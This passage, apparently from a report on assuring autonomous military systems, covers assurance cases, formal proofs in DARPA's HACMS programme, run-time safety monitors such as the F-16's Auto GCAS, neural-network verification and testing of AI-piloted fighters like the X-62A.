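Checking more of a system's decisions makes a rise in its error rate much easier to detect. Suppose the patrol boat misidentified 2% of vessels in tests, and that rate has doubled to 4% in service. If staff check 100 identifications and raise an alarm at five or more errors, they have a 37% chance of noticing the change, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. If they check 1,000 and raise an alarm at 30 or more errors, they have about a 95% chance of noticing and a 2% chance of a false alarm. Somebody also has to establish what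 each vessel was, which may be impossible in combat.

### An assurance case for a patrol boat

An assurance case brings all this evidence together. The Department of Defense's 2015 strategy defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe and secure. The case consists of a claim about what is supposed to be true, evidence in the form of results and records, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. The format grew out of the safety cases that European industries such as nuclear power and transport had used for years. Lyons and colleagues' proposal to certify a system partly by making it transparent to its users could supply some of the evidence.

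For an unarmed patrol boat, the main claim might be that it is acceptably unlikely to injure anyone on patrols within 20 nautical miles of its port, in waves up to two metres high, with a particular version of its software. Four narrower claims could support it:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The boat detects vessels in time | Its detection range exceeds the distance it needs to avoid them | Sea trials in different light and weather |
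| It chooses a safe course | Its decisions are sound, and not merely lucky | Simulations and decision logs |
| It can carry out its decisions | Its engine and steering rarely fail, and monitoring finds most failing parts before departure | Bench tests, repair records and HUMS data |
| It reaches a safe state after a failure | A separate system can stop it | Trials with deliberately disabled parts |

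HUMS data matter mainly for the third claim. Suppose the steering would fail on 1 patrol in 500 without monitoring, and HUMS finds 70% of failing parts while the boat is in port. The steering would then fail on about 1 patrol in 1,700. If the separate stopping system works in 99% of steering failures, both systems would fail on about 1 patrol in 170,000. But if 5% of steering failures came from a loss of electrical power that also disabled the stopping system, both would fail on about 1 patrol in 28,000. The case therefore needs evidence that the stopping system has its own power supply.

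HUMS can also test the assumptions behind the case. Suppose rough water wears out the boat's steering ten times as fast as calm water, and the designers calculated a steering life of 2,000 hours by assuming the boat would spend 10% of its time in rough water. If accelerometers show that it spends 30% of its time there, the steering wears almost twice as fast as expected and will last only about 1,030 hours. The owner can then replace the steering sooner or keep the boat in port on rough days. HUMS data can't check the second claim in this way, because that claim concerns the software's decisions, not the condition of the boat's parts.

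Someone has to keep an assurance case up to date, so *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) divides the work into preparing, establishing and maintaining assurance. Assurance cases are harder to judge than to assemble. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) reports on discussions with people involved in certification, who saw a need for objective criteria so that different auditors would reach the same verdict. Suppliers may also want to keep some of their evidence secret.

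A well-organised safety case can also hide poor reasoning. In 2006 a Nimrod, a crewed British patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway.

Writing down in advance what evidence would be enough to reject each claim makes it harder to keep defending such an assumption against contrary results. For the patrol boat, the owner could agree to withdraw the 70% figure if HUMS missed at least six of the next ten steering faults. The chance of that happening would be less than 5% if the figure were correct.

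## Formal proof and run-time safety monitors, from 2012

Some claims in an assurance case are hard to support with tests, such as the claim that an uncrewed aircraft accepts commands only from its own operators. Thousands of hours without an intrusion would be weak evidence, because an attacker looks for inputs that the testers never tried. A mathematical proof can cover every input. In 2012 DARPA began a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), in which researchers tried to build software for real aircraft that was backed by such proofs.

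Software that plans routes or recognises objects is usually too complex for formal proof. Engineers can instead add a simple, trusted monitor that overrides the software before it breaks a safety limit, an approach called run-time assurance. One such monitor, on the F-16 fighter, has saved at least 13 pilots.

### What HACMS proved

HACMS used two aircraft. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that researchers developed their tools on a small open-source quadcopter, and engineers with access to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird then applied them to that helicopter. The Little Bird weighs about 2.1 tonnes and can fly with or without a pilot. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that a "red team" of professional testers first attacked the original software of both aircraft, breaking into the quadcopter easily and into the helicopter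 within an hour.

Each aircraft has a flight computer that keeps it in the air and a mission computer that communicates with the ground station and runs the camera. The team installed seL4 on the mission computer. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel that controls which programs can use which parts of memory. Its developers had proved, with a computer checking every step, that its executable code matches its specification. They had also proved that it isolates programs from each other unless the design connects them. An attacker who takes over the camera software therefore cannot use it to alter the program that stores the route.

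The team also wrote a contract for each component, which states what the component assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs. A tool then tried to prove a requirement for the whole aircraft from these contracts. A simplified version might run as follows:

1. The decryption program passes on only commands that really came from the ground station.
2. The flight computer receives commands only from the decryption program.
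3. The flight computer acts only on commands it receives.

Together, these statements guarantee that the aircraft acts only on commands from its ground station. If a designer later connects the camera software to the flight computer, the second statement becomes false, the proof fails, and the tool prints a sequence of events that breaks the requirement. Cofer and colleagues used this method to check that the helicopter obeys each ground station only within that station's authority. The tool assumes that the contracts of the smallest components hold, so engineers had to support those separately by model checking or ordinary testing.

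Much of the new code was in Ivory, a programming language that prevents common errors such as writing outside a program's own memory. An Ivory program can still be incorrect, for example by calculating the wrong steering angle. DARPA (2025) reports that the team rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code. The table shows the extent of the work on each aircraft.

| Part | Quadcopter | Helicopter |
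|---|---|---|
| Mission computer's kernel | Proved | Proved |
| Flight computer's operating system | Formally verified | Commercial product, not proved |
| Flight control software | All in Ivory | Partly in Ivory |
| Camera software | Not trusted, isolated by the kernel | Not trusted, isolated by the kernel |

The helicopter's flight hardware required the commercial operating system. The team accepted it because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The tool that assembled the final software was also mostly unproved.

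### What the testers could and could not do

The red team had the design documents, the source code and the results of the analysis. In flight tests of the helicopter, one attack used a doctored maintenance device in a USB socket to introduce a virus meant to spread through the mission computer and disable the camera. In another, the camera software tried to change the route and send the helicopter into forbidden airspace. *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2019) reports that the attackers compromised some subsystems but could not affect the safe operation of the aircraft. This is the intended result of isolation, which limits the damage from break-ins but does not prevent all of them.

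The red team found no exploitable weakness in the rebuilt parts of either aircraft, and its final report called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack". Two test pilots were on board the helicopter during one attack, which DARPA presents as a sign of its confidence. The safety pilot could switch off the autonomous functions and fly by hand, so the risk to the pilots was smaller than DARPA's account suggests. In August 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to attack the quadcopter. Gernot Heiser (2021), who had worked on the project, reports that they failed.

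The testers' failure is useful evidence because they were free to look for anything the proofs had left out. The evidence is limited, though, because a national intelligence service could search for far longer.

The design could not prevent every attack. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an enemy can always jam the radio link, so they required only that the aircraft follow a prepared procedure when it loses contact. They also assumed that an authorised user may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft. An enemy who steals that user's identity can do the same, and the researchers saw no straightforward defence against this.

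### What a proof takes for granted

A proof about a program relies on a mathematical model of the processor that runs it. If the real chip has a design flaw, or radiation changes a value in its memory, the program may do something that the proof rules out. Health monitoring can help a little, because some memory chips correct small errors and count them. A rising count can reveal a failing chip before the errors become too large to correct.

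Software that has been formally proved correct also depends on its sensors. If an enemy broadcast false satellite navigation signals and the receiver reported a position two kilometres from the true one, an autopilot with no programming errors would still steer to the wrong place. Encrypting the operators' commands would not help, because the false signals arrive through a different radio.

Finally, a program can be correct only relative to its specification. If the engineers forget to require that the aircraft stay out of civilian airspace, the proof will be valid and the aircraft may still fly there.

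Proofs have also taken a lot of work. The developers of seL4 estimate that verifying it took about 20 person-years, although the kernel is small. AI models can now write proofs that a computer checks, which should reduce the work.

Making proofs easier to produce matters most for software that changes often. An update can make thousands of hours of test evidence nearly worthless, but an AI system could write a new proof for each version. A separate program checks every step, so nobody has to trust the AI. People still have to read the theorem to confirm that it states the property they need, and check its assumptions about chips and sensors, which are no more reliable when the proof is easier to produce.

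### How run-time assurance works

For a complex planner, it is hard even to write down what a correct decision would be in every situation. Proofs about neural networks exist, but Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, note that the complexity of these networks often rules out rigorous guarantees. Run-time assurance avoids the problem by separating safety from performance. Several times a second, the system goes through these steps:

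1. The primary controller proposes a command. It may be a planner, a neural network or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove it correct.
2. The monitor predicts the vehicle's state after one short interval under that command.
3. The monitor checks whether a simple backup manoeuvre could still keep the vehicle within its safety limit from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through unchanged. If not, the backup controller takes over.

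*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) expresses the switching rule as a formula, which in simplified notation is

u = u_primary if the predicted state is in S, and u = u_backup otherwise.

Here u is the command the vehicle carries out, and S is the safe set, which contains every state from which the backup can still prevent a violation. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish S from the larger set of states that currently break no rule. In their example, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything yet, but its brakes cannot stop it in time. A monitor that acted only after a rule was broken would always be too late.

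A geofence, a boundary that an aircraft must not cross, shows how to calculate the safe set. Suppose a drone flies at 50 m/s and its backup manoeuvre is a level turn with a 45-degree bank. The radius of the turn is

r = v²/(g × tan φ) = 50²/(9.81 × 1) = 255 m,

where v is the speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. A drone heading straight for the boundary gets 255 metres closer to it before the turn brings it parallel. If a second passes before the turn takes effect, the drone covers another 50 metres, so the monitor must act about 305 metres from the boundary.

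The monitor runs ten checks a second, and the drone moves 5 metres between them. At 312 metres, the monitor predicts a distance of 307 metres and lets the planner's command through. At the next check it predicts 302 metres, which is too close, and the backup turn begins.

The distance depends on wind and approach angle as well as speed and bank. With a 10 m/s wind blowing towards the boundary, the monitor must act at about 400 metres, because the wind pushes the drone towards the boundary throughout the turn. With no wind and a shallow approach of 30 degrees to the boundary, 59 metres is enough. A monitor with a fixed limit of 305 metres would therefore act too late in the wind and far too early on the shallow approach. Hobbs and colleagues also describe filters that adjust a command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe, which interferes less than switching to a hard turn.

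The monitor does not depend on how the primary controller works, so engineers can update the planner without verifying the monitor again. It also makes testing easier. Suppose the planner sends the drone towards the boundary once in 100 hours, and the monitor or its backup fails once in 1,000 such cases. The drone then crosses the boundary once in 100,000 hours. Demonstrating that rate directly would take about 300,000 failure-free hours. Testers can instead deliberately provoke about 3,000 activations without a failure to demonstrate that the monitor fails no more than once in 1,000 activations, as long as the situations they create resemble those in service.

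A bad update can still make the drone less safe. If the new planner steers the drone toward the boundary ten times as often, the drone will cross it ten times as often, even with the same monitor. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe run-time assurance as a way to increase confidence in a vehicle, though it still requires some confidence in the primary controller.

### Ground collision avoidance on the F-16

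In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled the nose up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The primary controller was a person, but Auto GCAS would have worked the same way with a computer flying.

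Auto GCAS compares the terrain ahead with the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery now. Skoog (2009), in *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, explains that the system takes terrain heights from a digital map and keeps only the highest point at each distance ahead, which produces a simple terrain profile. The predicted path includes the delay before the aircraft responds, the roll to wings level, a 5 g pull and the climb afterwards, and it accounts for the aircraft's weight, the equipment it carries and its available thrust. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the computer repeats this comparison constantly and commands the recovery if the predicted path would meet the terrain profile.

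A simple altitude limit would work much less well. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant 200 m/s, takes two seconds to roll level and then pulls 5 g. It loses about 830 metres before levelling out from a 60-degree dive, but only about 330 metres from a 30-degree dive. A limit high enough for the steep dive would interrupt many safe manoeuvres, and lowering it to suit the shallow dive would start the recovery too late in the steep one.

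Unnecessary interventions had held this technology back for years. *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (Huffman, Skoog and colleagues, 1998) identified excessive nuisance warnings as the main limitation of existing systems, because pilots soon learned to ignore them. According to Skoog, Auto GCAS's designers therefore ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the mission. This order makes sense because the system cannot prevent collisions if pilots switch it off, as they will if it makes needless recoveries during low-level attacks.

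A warning has to leave time for the pilot to react, and in the 60-degree dive the aircraft loses another 173 metres of height for each second of reaction time. An automatic recovery needs no such allowance, so it can start after almost any pilot would have pulled up. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) defines a nuisance-free recovery as one that uses the strongest permitted manoeuvre and just reaches the edge of a preset safety buffer above the ground. Engineers used a pilot-triggered version of the recovery to find out what pilots regard as a nuisance, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*.

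The buffer has to cover errors in the map, the navigation system and the autopilot. A bigger buffer protects against larger errors but brings back needless recoveries, so the test programme measured how much each source contributed to the total error.

Such a system is awkward to test. A Navy programme manager quoted by Defense Daily asked, "how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". On the F-16, Skoog's team simulated every run before flying it and began with recoveries that left the pilot at least four seconds to take over. They then reduced this to three, two and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew became uncomfortable. An earlier programme had flown more than 2,500 automatic recoveries on a test F-16 over 22 years, with more than 40 pilots. If all had succeeded with the same software, they would support a failure rate below about 1 in 830 activations.

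The latest count of pilots and aircraft saved by Auto GCAS comes from Lockheed Martin, which developed the system with the Air Force and NASA. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026), a report in Russian, quoted the head of the company's Israeli division as saying that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same count but refers to 2020 as the future, so the figure may omit recent cases.

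Saving 12 aircraft in 12 years is impressive but does not establish how reliable the system is. Even a perfect record in 12 emergencies would by itself show, with 95% confidence, only that the system works at least 78% of the time. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* makes the much stronger claim that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for three-quarters of all deaths in F-16s, so a much lower success rate would still save many lives.

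Naval Aviation News (2026) reports that the F-16 saves led the Marine Corps to press for a version of the system for its older F/A-18s, and Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s. According to Aviation Week, the Navy will also fit it to its newer F/A-18s and to the Growler, a related electronic-warfare aircraft.

Many drones climb too slowly to use the F-16's manoeuvre. openGCAS's *GCAS details* describes open-source software that calculates three escape paths, one straight up and a climbing turn to each side. A slow aircraft can often turn away from a cliff that it could not climb over. A monitor with three paths can also wait to intervene until the last usable one is about to become unusable.

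### When the backup is damaged

The safe set is correct only if the vehicle can perform the backup manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from the model. If a worn actuator limits the geofenced drone to a 30-degree bank, its turn radius grows from 255 to 441 metres, and the monitor must act 491 metres from the boundary. If the monitor still follows its original rule and waits until 305 metres, the drone will cross the boundary by 186 metres.

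The monitor should therefore adjust its safety limit using HUMS data. A residual test could detect that the actuator is stopping short, and the monitor would then recalculate the radius and move its limit out to 491 metres. A false alarm does little harm here, because the drone loses only a strip of airspace near the boundary and can continue its mission. It is therefore reasonable to make this alarm more sensitive than one that would send the aircraft home.

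The timing of a fault is a harder problem. If the actuator fails when the drone is 400 metres from the boundary and flying straight towards it, the drone is already outside the new safe set. Even if it turned immediately, it would cross the boundary by about 90 metres. Designers can allow for this by using the 491-metre limit at all times, which reduces the usable airspace on every flight, or by adding another backup such as a parachute. Some faults leave no backup. The Predator that crashed in Nevada, for example, could not have rolled level even if a monitor had commanded it to.

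The sensors need the same attention, because if the monitor and the planner share a satellite receiver, one false position will mislead both. Auto GCAS checks the integrity of its own data and manoeuvres only when it is reasonably certain that the manoeuvre will not make matters worse. This rule is sensible when there is a pilot in the cockpit, who will usually avoid the ground without help. On an uncrewed vehicle, a monitor that does not act leaves the unproved controller in control, so its designers also need a safe response to doubtful data, such as climbing and slowing down.

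### Safety limits that are hard to write down

A monitor can easily check the rule "do not hit the ground" by using instruments and maps to confirm that the aircraft is higher than the terrain. There is no comparable formula for "do not attack the wrong target", because the monitor would have to identify the target, which is the judgement the unproved software may have got wrong. A second classifier could check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes, as separately written programs do.

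The backup is often simple, since a drone can usually hold its fire until the moment of release. But holding fire is not always safe, because a ship's defensive gun that doesn't fire may let a missile through.

A monitor can still enforce the parts of an order that engineers can express in numbers. It could block the use of a weapon outside a set area, after a set time or within 500 metres of a listed hospital. These rules would prevent some serious errors, but they would not stop a drone from attacking a farm truck that it mistook for a military one inside the permitted area.

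Researchers are extending the method to whole missions. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most existing work concerns the vehicle's immediate safety, such as avoiding collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command leaves the vehicle able to reach its remaining checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its remaining budget. Such a monitor might catch an uncrewed truck that passes every collision check but takes a detour that leaves it without fuel for the return journey. The new checks rely on quantities that can be measured, such as distance and fuel, so they do not make it easier to recognise a lawful target.

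### How developers verify autonomy in practice

Most developers of autonomous systems use less demanding methods than HACMS or Auto GCAS. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of practitioners about their projects, conducted from April to June 2019. Of the 110 people who went beyond the opening questions, only 32 to 41 answered most of the questions on verification and certification. Space was the most common field, at 40%, and 13% worked on military systems.

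Of 32 respondents, 18 (56%) had specifically verified and validated the autonomous functions. The researchers recruited through personal contacts, mailing lists and conferences, so the respondents were not a random sample. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share could plausibly lie between about 39% and 73%. The most common methods were simulation, unit and integration testing, and reading through models or code by hand. Automated analysis of models, the category closest to HACMS's methods, was the least common, at 3%. Only four of 36 respondents had verified security, and about a quarter of the projects had gone through certification.

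The survey also covers an earlier kind of autonomy, in which machine learning accounted for only 12% of the autonomous components and explicit rules for 35%. Developers who now rely on learned components may test them differently, and Goseva-Popstojanova and colleagues are repeating the survey to find out.

Many projects monitored their software while it ran, most often by checking that variables stayed within expected ranges. When a check failed, the two most common responses were notifying a human operator (30%) and handing over control to one (20%), neither of which is possible on a vehicle that has lost its radio link.

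## Testing systems that learn from data, from 2017

A vehicle that has lost its radio link has to recognise its surroundings by itself, and increasingly it does this with a neural network. A neural network is a program with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which turn an input such as a camera image into an output such as "tank". During training, an algorithm runs the network on labelled examples and adjusts the weights to reduce its errors, so programmers don't write the rules that the network follows.

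Verification compares a system with its written requirements, but nobody can write down exactly what "looks like a tank" means. A rule requiring tracks and a long barrel would fail when a hedge hides the tracks, and might accept an excavator. Developers use labelled images instead. If none of the images show a tank under snow, there is in effect no requirement for how the network should label one.

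Passing a test on one input is also weak evidence that a system will handle similar inputs correctly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest between programs that try to prove or disprove properties of neural networks. One set of problems used three networks that recognise road signs, the best of which labelled 96% of German signs correctly. The programs had to determine whether small changes to the pixels of nine images could change the networks' answers, with five different limits on the size of the change for each image. The winning program found such a change in 36 of the 45 cases and could not rule one out in the other nine.

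A programmer who edits one rule can at least see which rule changed, but retraining can change the network's response to every input at once. Suppose one version mislabels 50 of 1,000 test images and the next mislabels 40. The new version may have corrected 30 errors and introduced 20 others. If those 20 are all images of ambulances, the new version is probably worse.

### Proving properties of a collision avoidance network

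Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, showed that mathematical proof could verify some neural networks of practical size. They studied a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. The system's designers had calculated the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about whether it would fit in certified aircraft computers. The designers then trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than 3 megabytes.

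Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side, and the system selects the one with the lowest score. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks to use.

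Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. But distance and speed vary continuously, so any set of tests leaves gaps between the tested values. Katz and colleagues wanted proofs that covered every value.

Each network contains 300 nodes. A node adds up weighted values from the previous layer, passes on the total if it is positive, and passes on zero otherwise. A tiny example shows how to prove something about such nodes. Suppose the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the network calculates

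a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b.

Engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1. Each node can reach 1 on its own, so adding their maximum values shows only that y cannot exceed 2. Splitting the problem into two cases gives a tighter bound. If x is zero or positive, b is zero and y equals x. If x is negative, a is zero and y equals −x. Therefore, y never exceeds 1 for any input in the range.

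Splitting all 300 nodes this way would produce about 2 × 10^90 cases. Reluplex avoids most of them. It extends a standard method for solving linear inequalities to search for an input that violates the property. It lets nodes temporarily break their rule while it adjusts the values, and splits a node into two cases only after several corrections have failed. If every case ends in a contradiction, no such input exists and the property is proved. Katz and colleagues often found that they needed to split only about 10% of the nodes.

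| Property | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41, out of time on 4 |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst advice | 36 | Proved for 1, refuted for 35 |
| The advice is never "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all |
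| If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Out of time |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Refuted |

The 35 refutations were acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may continue to advise a turn when the other aircraft is far away. The property was at fault because it did not allow for this. The refutation in the last row was a real error, because the network did not match the original table. Simulations had also exposed the mismatch, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining.

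Katz and colleagues could not completely guarantee Reluplex's results because it rounds its numbers. The properties they proved each concern a single piece of advice, so proving that an aircraft avoids a collision by following the advice would also require a model of how both aircraft move.

### Larger networks and the difficulty of specifying perception

Verification programs have improved greatly since then. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 25 sets of problems. The 2026 contest had 13 programs and 30 sets. Three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu problems, proving 139 and refuting 47, with under two minutes allowed for each. Reluplex had averaged more than two and a half hours per network on one of the properties in the table.

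The ACAS Xu networks have about 13,000 weights each, while the largest network in the 2026 contest has 138 million and takes images of 150,528 numbers as input. The winning program proved all 18 properties set for that network. Some of the contest problems used health-monitoring networks, which estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part. Their properties included limits on how much the estimate may change when sensor readings vary slightly. Several programs settled all 62 of these problems, proving 45 properties and refuting 17.

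The verification programs can make mistakes too. Eight of the 13 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, was not among the eight. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

Perception is harder to verify because its requirements are hard to state. The ACAS Xu properties refer to distances and angles, but a camera produces pixels, and no formula defines which combinations of pixels show a tank. Most perception properties in the contest therefore concern robustness. A network is robust at a particular image if the label it gives that image stays the same whenever no pixel changes by more than a small amount, ε.

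A network that labels every image "truck" is perfectly robust, so engineers also have to measure accuracy. The proof also covers only tiny changes to the chosen images. Turning a tank by a few degrees can change many pixels by far more than ε. One set of problems in the contest covers camera movements, but they are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

Accuracy also falls when engineers train a network so that its labels can be proved to withstand small changes to an image. One network trained this way labelled 84% of small test images correctly. For 66% of the images, a program could also prove that the correct label would stay the same if every pixel's brightness changed by up to 2 levels out of 255. A similar network trained for changes of up to 8 levels labelled only 57% of the images correctly, and the program could prove that the correct label would withstand those larger changes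 for only 35%.

Another approach adds a second network that generates images from physical quantities. Ladner and colleagues describe a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The combined network takes as input the aircraft's position and heading relative to the centre line, plus two numbers that vary the surroundings. Engineers can then state requirements in terms of position and heading. Several programs settled all 60 problems of this type. But the proofs cover only images the generator can produce, so they don't apply to a wet taxiway with reflected lights if the generator never produces one.

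### Covering the operating envelope

For most perception software, then, testers still have to choose scenarios. Suppose the operating envelope of a reconnaissance drone has ten conditions, such as light, visibility and type of ground, with five settings each. Choosing scenarios in proportion to how often the drone will encounter them gives a fair estimate of average performance but includes few difficult cases. Testers might instead cover every pair of settings, as the Remote Agent's testers did, which takes at least 25 scenarios, or every combination of four, which takes at least 625.

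Even a much larger test programme can miss rare combinations of conditions. Suppose the drone misidentifies vehicles only when fog, dawn, wet ground and a partly hidden vehicle occur together. If testers choose settings at random, each scenario has a 1 in 625 chance of including all four, so 1,000 scenarios have a 20% chance of missing the combination. If the failure also depended on a fifth setting, the chance of missing it would be 73%.

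Testers can also underestimate how often such combinations occur if they treat the conditions as independent. If fog is present 5% of the time, a low sun 10% and wet ground 20%, multiplying the figures gives an estimate that all three coincide 0.1% of the time. But if half of all fog occurs when the sun is low, and fog always wets the ground, they coincide 2.5% of the time, which is 25 times as often. Weather records are therefore more useful than separate estimates for each condition.

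Testers can use fewer tests by searching for the limit of the conditions in which the system works. If a drone succeeds with 2,000 metres of visibility and fails with 1,000, the next test should be at 1,500. Six tests, each halving the remaining interval, locate the limit to within about 16 metres. Testers need several runs at each visibility because results vary. They also have to check that performance keeps declining as visibility worsens, since a learned component may fail at one visibility and work at a lower one.

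Most of these tests have to take place in simulation, so engineers need to record the simulator's predictions and then compare them with real flights. Suppose it predicts that the drone will detect a vehicle at an average of 4.0 kilometres, but the average over 25 flights is 3.4 kilometres, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The uncertainty in the flight average is only about 0.1 kilometres, so the simulator is almost certainly wrong. After correcting it, the engineers need to test it against new flights, because they may have adjusted it to match the old results without finding the cause of the error.

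A simulator that matches real flights in ordinary weather may still be inaccurate in fog at dawn. Testers need simulation most for rare conditions, where they have the fewest real flights to check it against. Training in simulation adds another risk. If a simulated fighter can turn slightly tighter than the real one, training will favour tactics that depend on the tighter turn.

### From simulated dogfights to the X-62A

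DARPA faced this problem in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which aimed to increase trust in combat autonomy. The programme's test problem was dogfighting, close-range combat in which each aircraft tries to get behind the other, according to *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021) reports that the programme started with a purely simulated contest to reduce risk. Eight teams entered software that ranged from written rules to networks that learned the whole task. In the 2020 final, the winning program, by Heron Systems, beat an experienced Air Force pilot 5–0, according to *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021).

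The programme then moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to fly under experimental control software. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) describes the first flights, in December 2022. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights up to September 2023, when the X-62A first flew against a crewed F-16.

Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the testers began the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to harder nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from meeting. Safety pilots on board could disconnect the AI independently, but never needed to during the dogfights.

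The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the 21 flights. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight software overnight and flew it the next morning. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) credits the aircraft's safety trip system with making it possible to fly new versions within hours without raising questions about airworthiness. AFRL also considers live flights critical for measuring how far the simulator differs from reality.

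The trials showed that a learned component could fly a fighter close to another aircraft under these safeguards. They provide little evidence of how often it would fail without the safeguards. Even 21 faultless flights by a single version would show, with 95% confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 13% of flights, and this software changed often. The safety pilots were also part of the system under test, and an uncrewed fighter would not have them. In September 2024, the X-62A tested software that enforces safety limits, a form of run-time assurance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports success at all 14 test points, but a human pilot was flying.

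Although the programme's goal was trust, Kohler reports no measurement of it. The unused safety switch is a poor measure, because a safety pilot might leave it alone out of confidence in the AI or because the aircraft never came near the agreed limits. The researchers could have measured calibrated trust by asking pilots before each engagement which manoeuvres they expected the AI to handle safely, then comparing their answers with what happened.

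*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that training for the programme could take years. It also describes two successor programmes. One plans to use ordinary front-line F-16s as test aircraft, and the other will study combat between several aircraft with incomplete information, which is closer to real air combat than a duel is.

### Uncrewed fighters in 2025 and 2026

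The US Air Force is also testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed fighters meant to fly alongside crewed ones. *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025) reports that Anduril emphasised the YFQ-44A's semiautonomous piloting when the aircraft began flying in October 2025.

A rival prototype, General Atomics' YFQ-42A, crashed in April 2026. The company's president, David Alexander, attributed the crash to a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. An autopilot turns commands into movements of the control surfaces, so even perfect tactical decisions could not have compensated for a serious fault in it. New aircraft still need thorough testing of their basic flight controls, however much attention their AI attracts.

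The Air Force nevertheless cleared the first of these aircraft for production in June (Scanlon, 2026, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*). In October it announced that it had controlled a YFQ-44A from an F-22 in flight (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). The same month, Rogoway (2026) reported in *Northrop Grumman's Talon Blue Collaborative Combat Aircraft Has Flown* that another competitor had flown.

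The YFQ-42A has since fired an air-to-air missile from its internal weapons bay. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reports that the target was digital. The shot could show that the missile left the bay safely, but not whether the aircraft could tell a real enemy from a friend. Single successes like these are also very weak evidence of reliability.

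### Monitoring for unfamiliar inputs

No test programme can include everything a vehicle will encounter, so engineers add monitors that check for inputs unlike those in the training data. Like a HUMS on a gearbox, a monitor on the perception system compares new readings with a record of what is normal.

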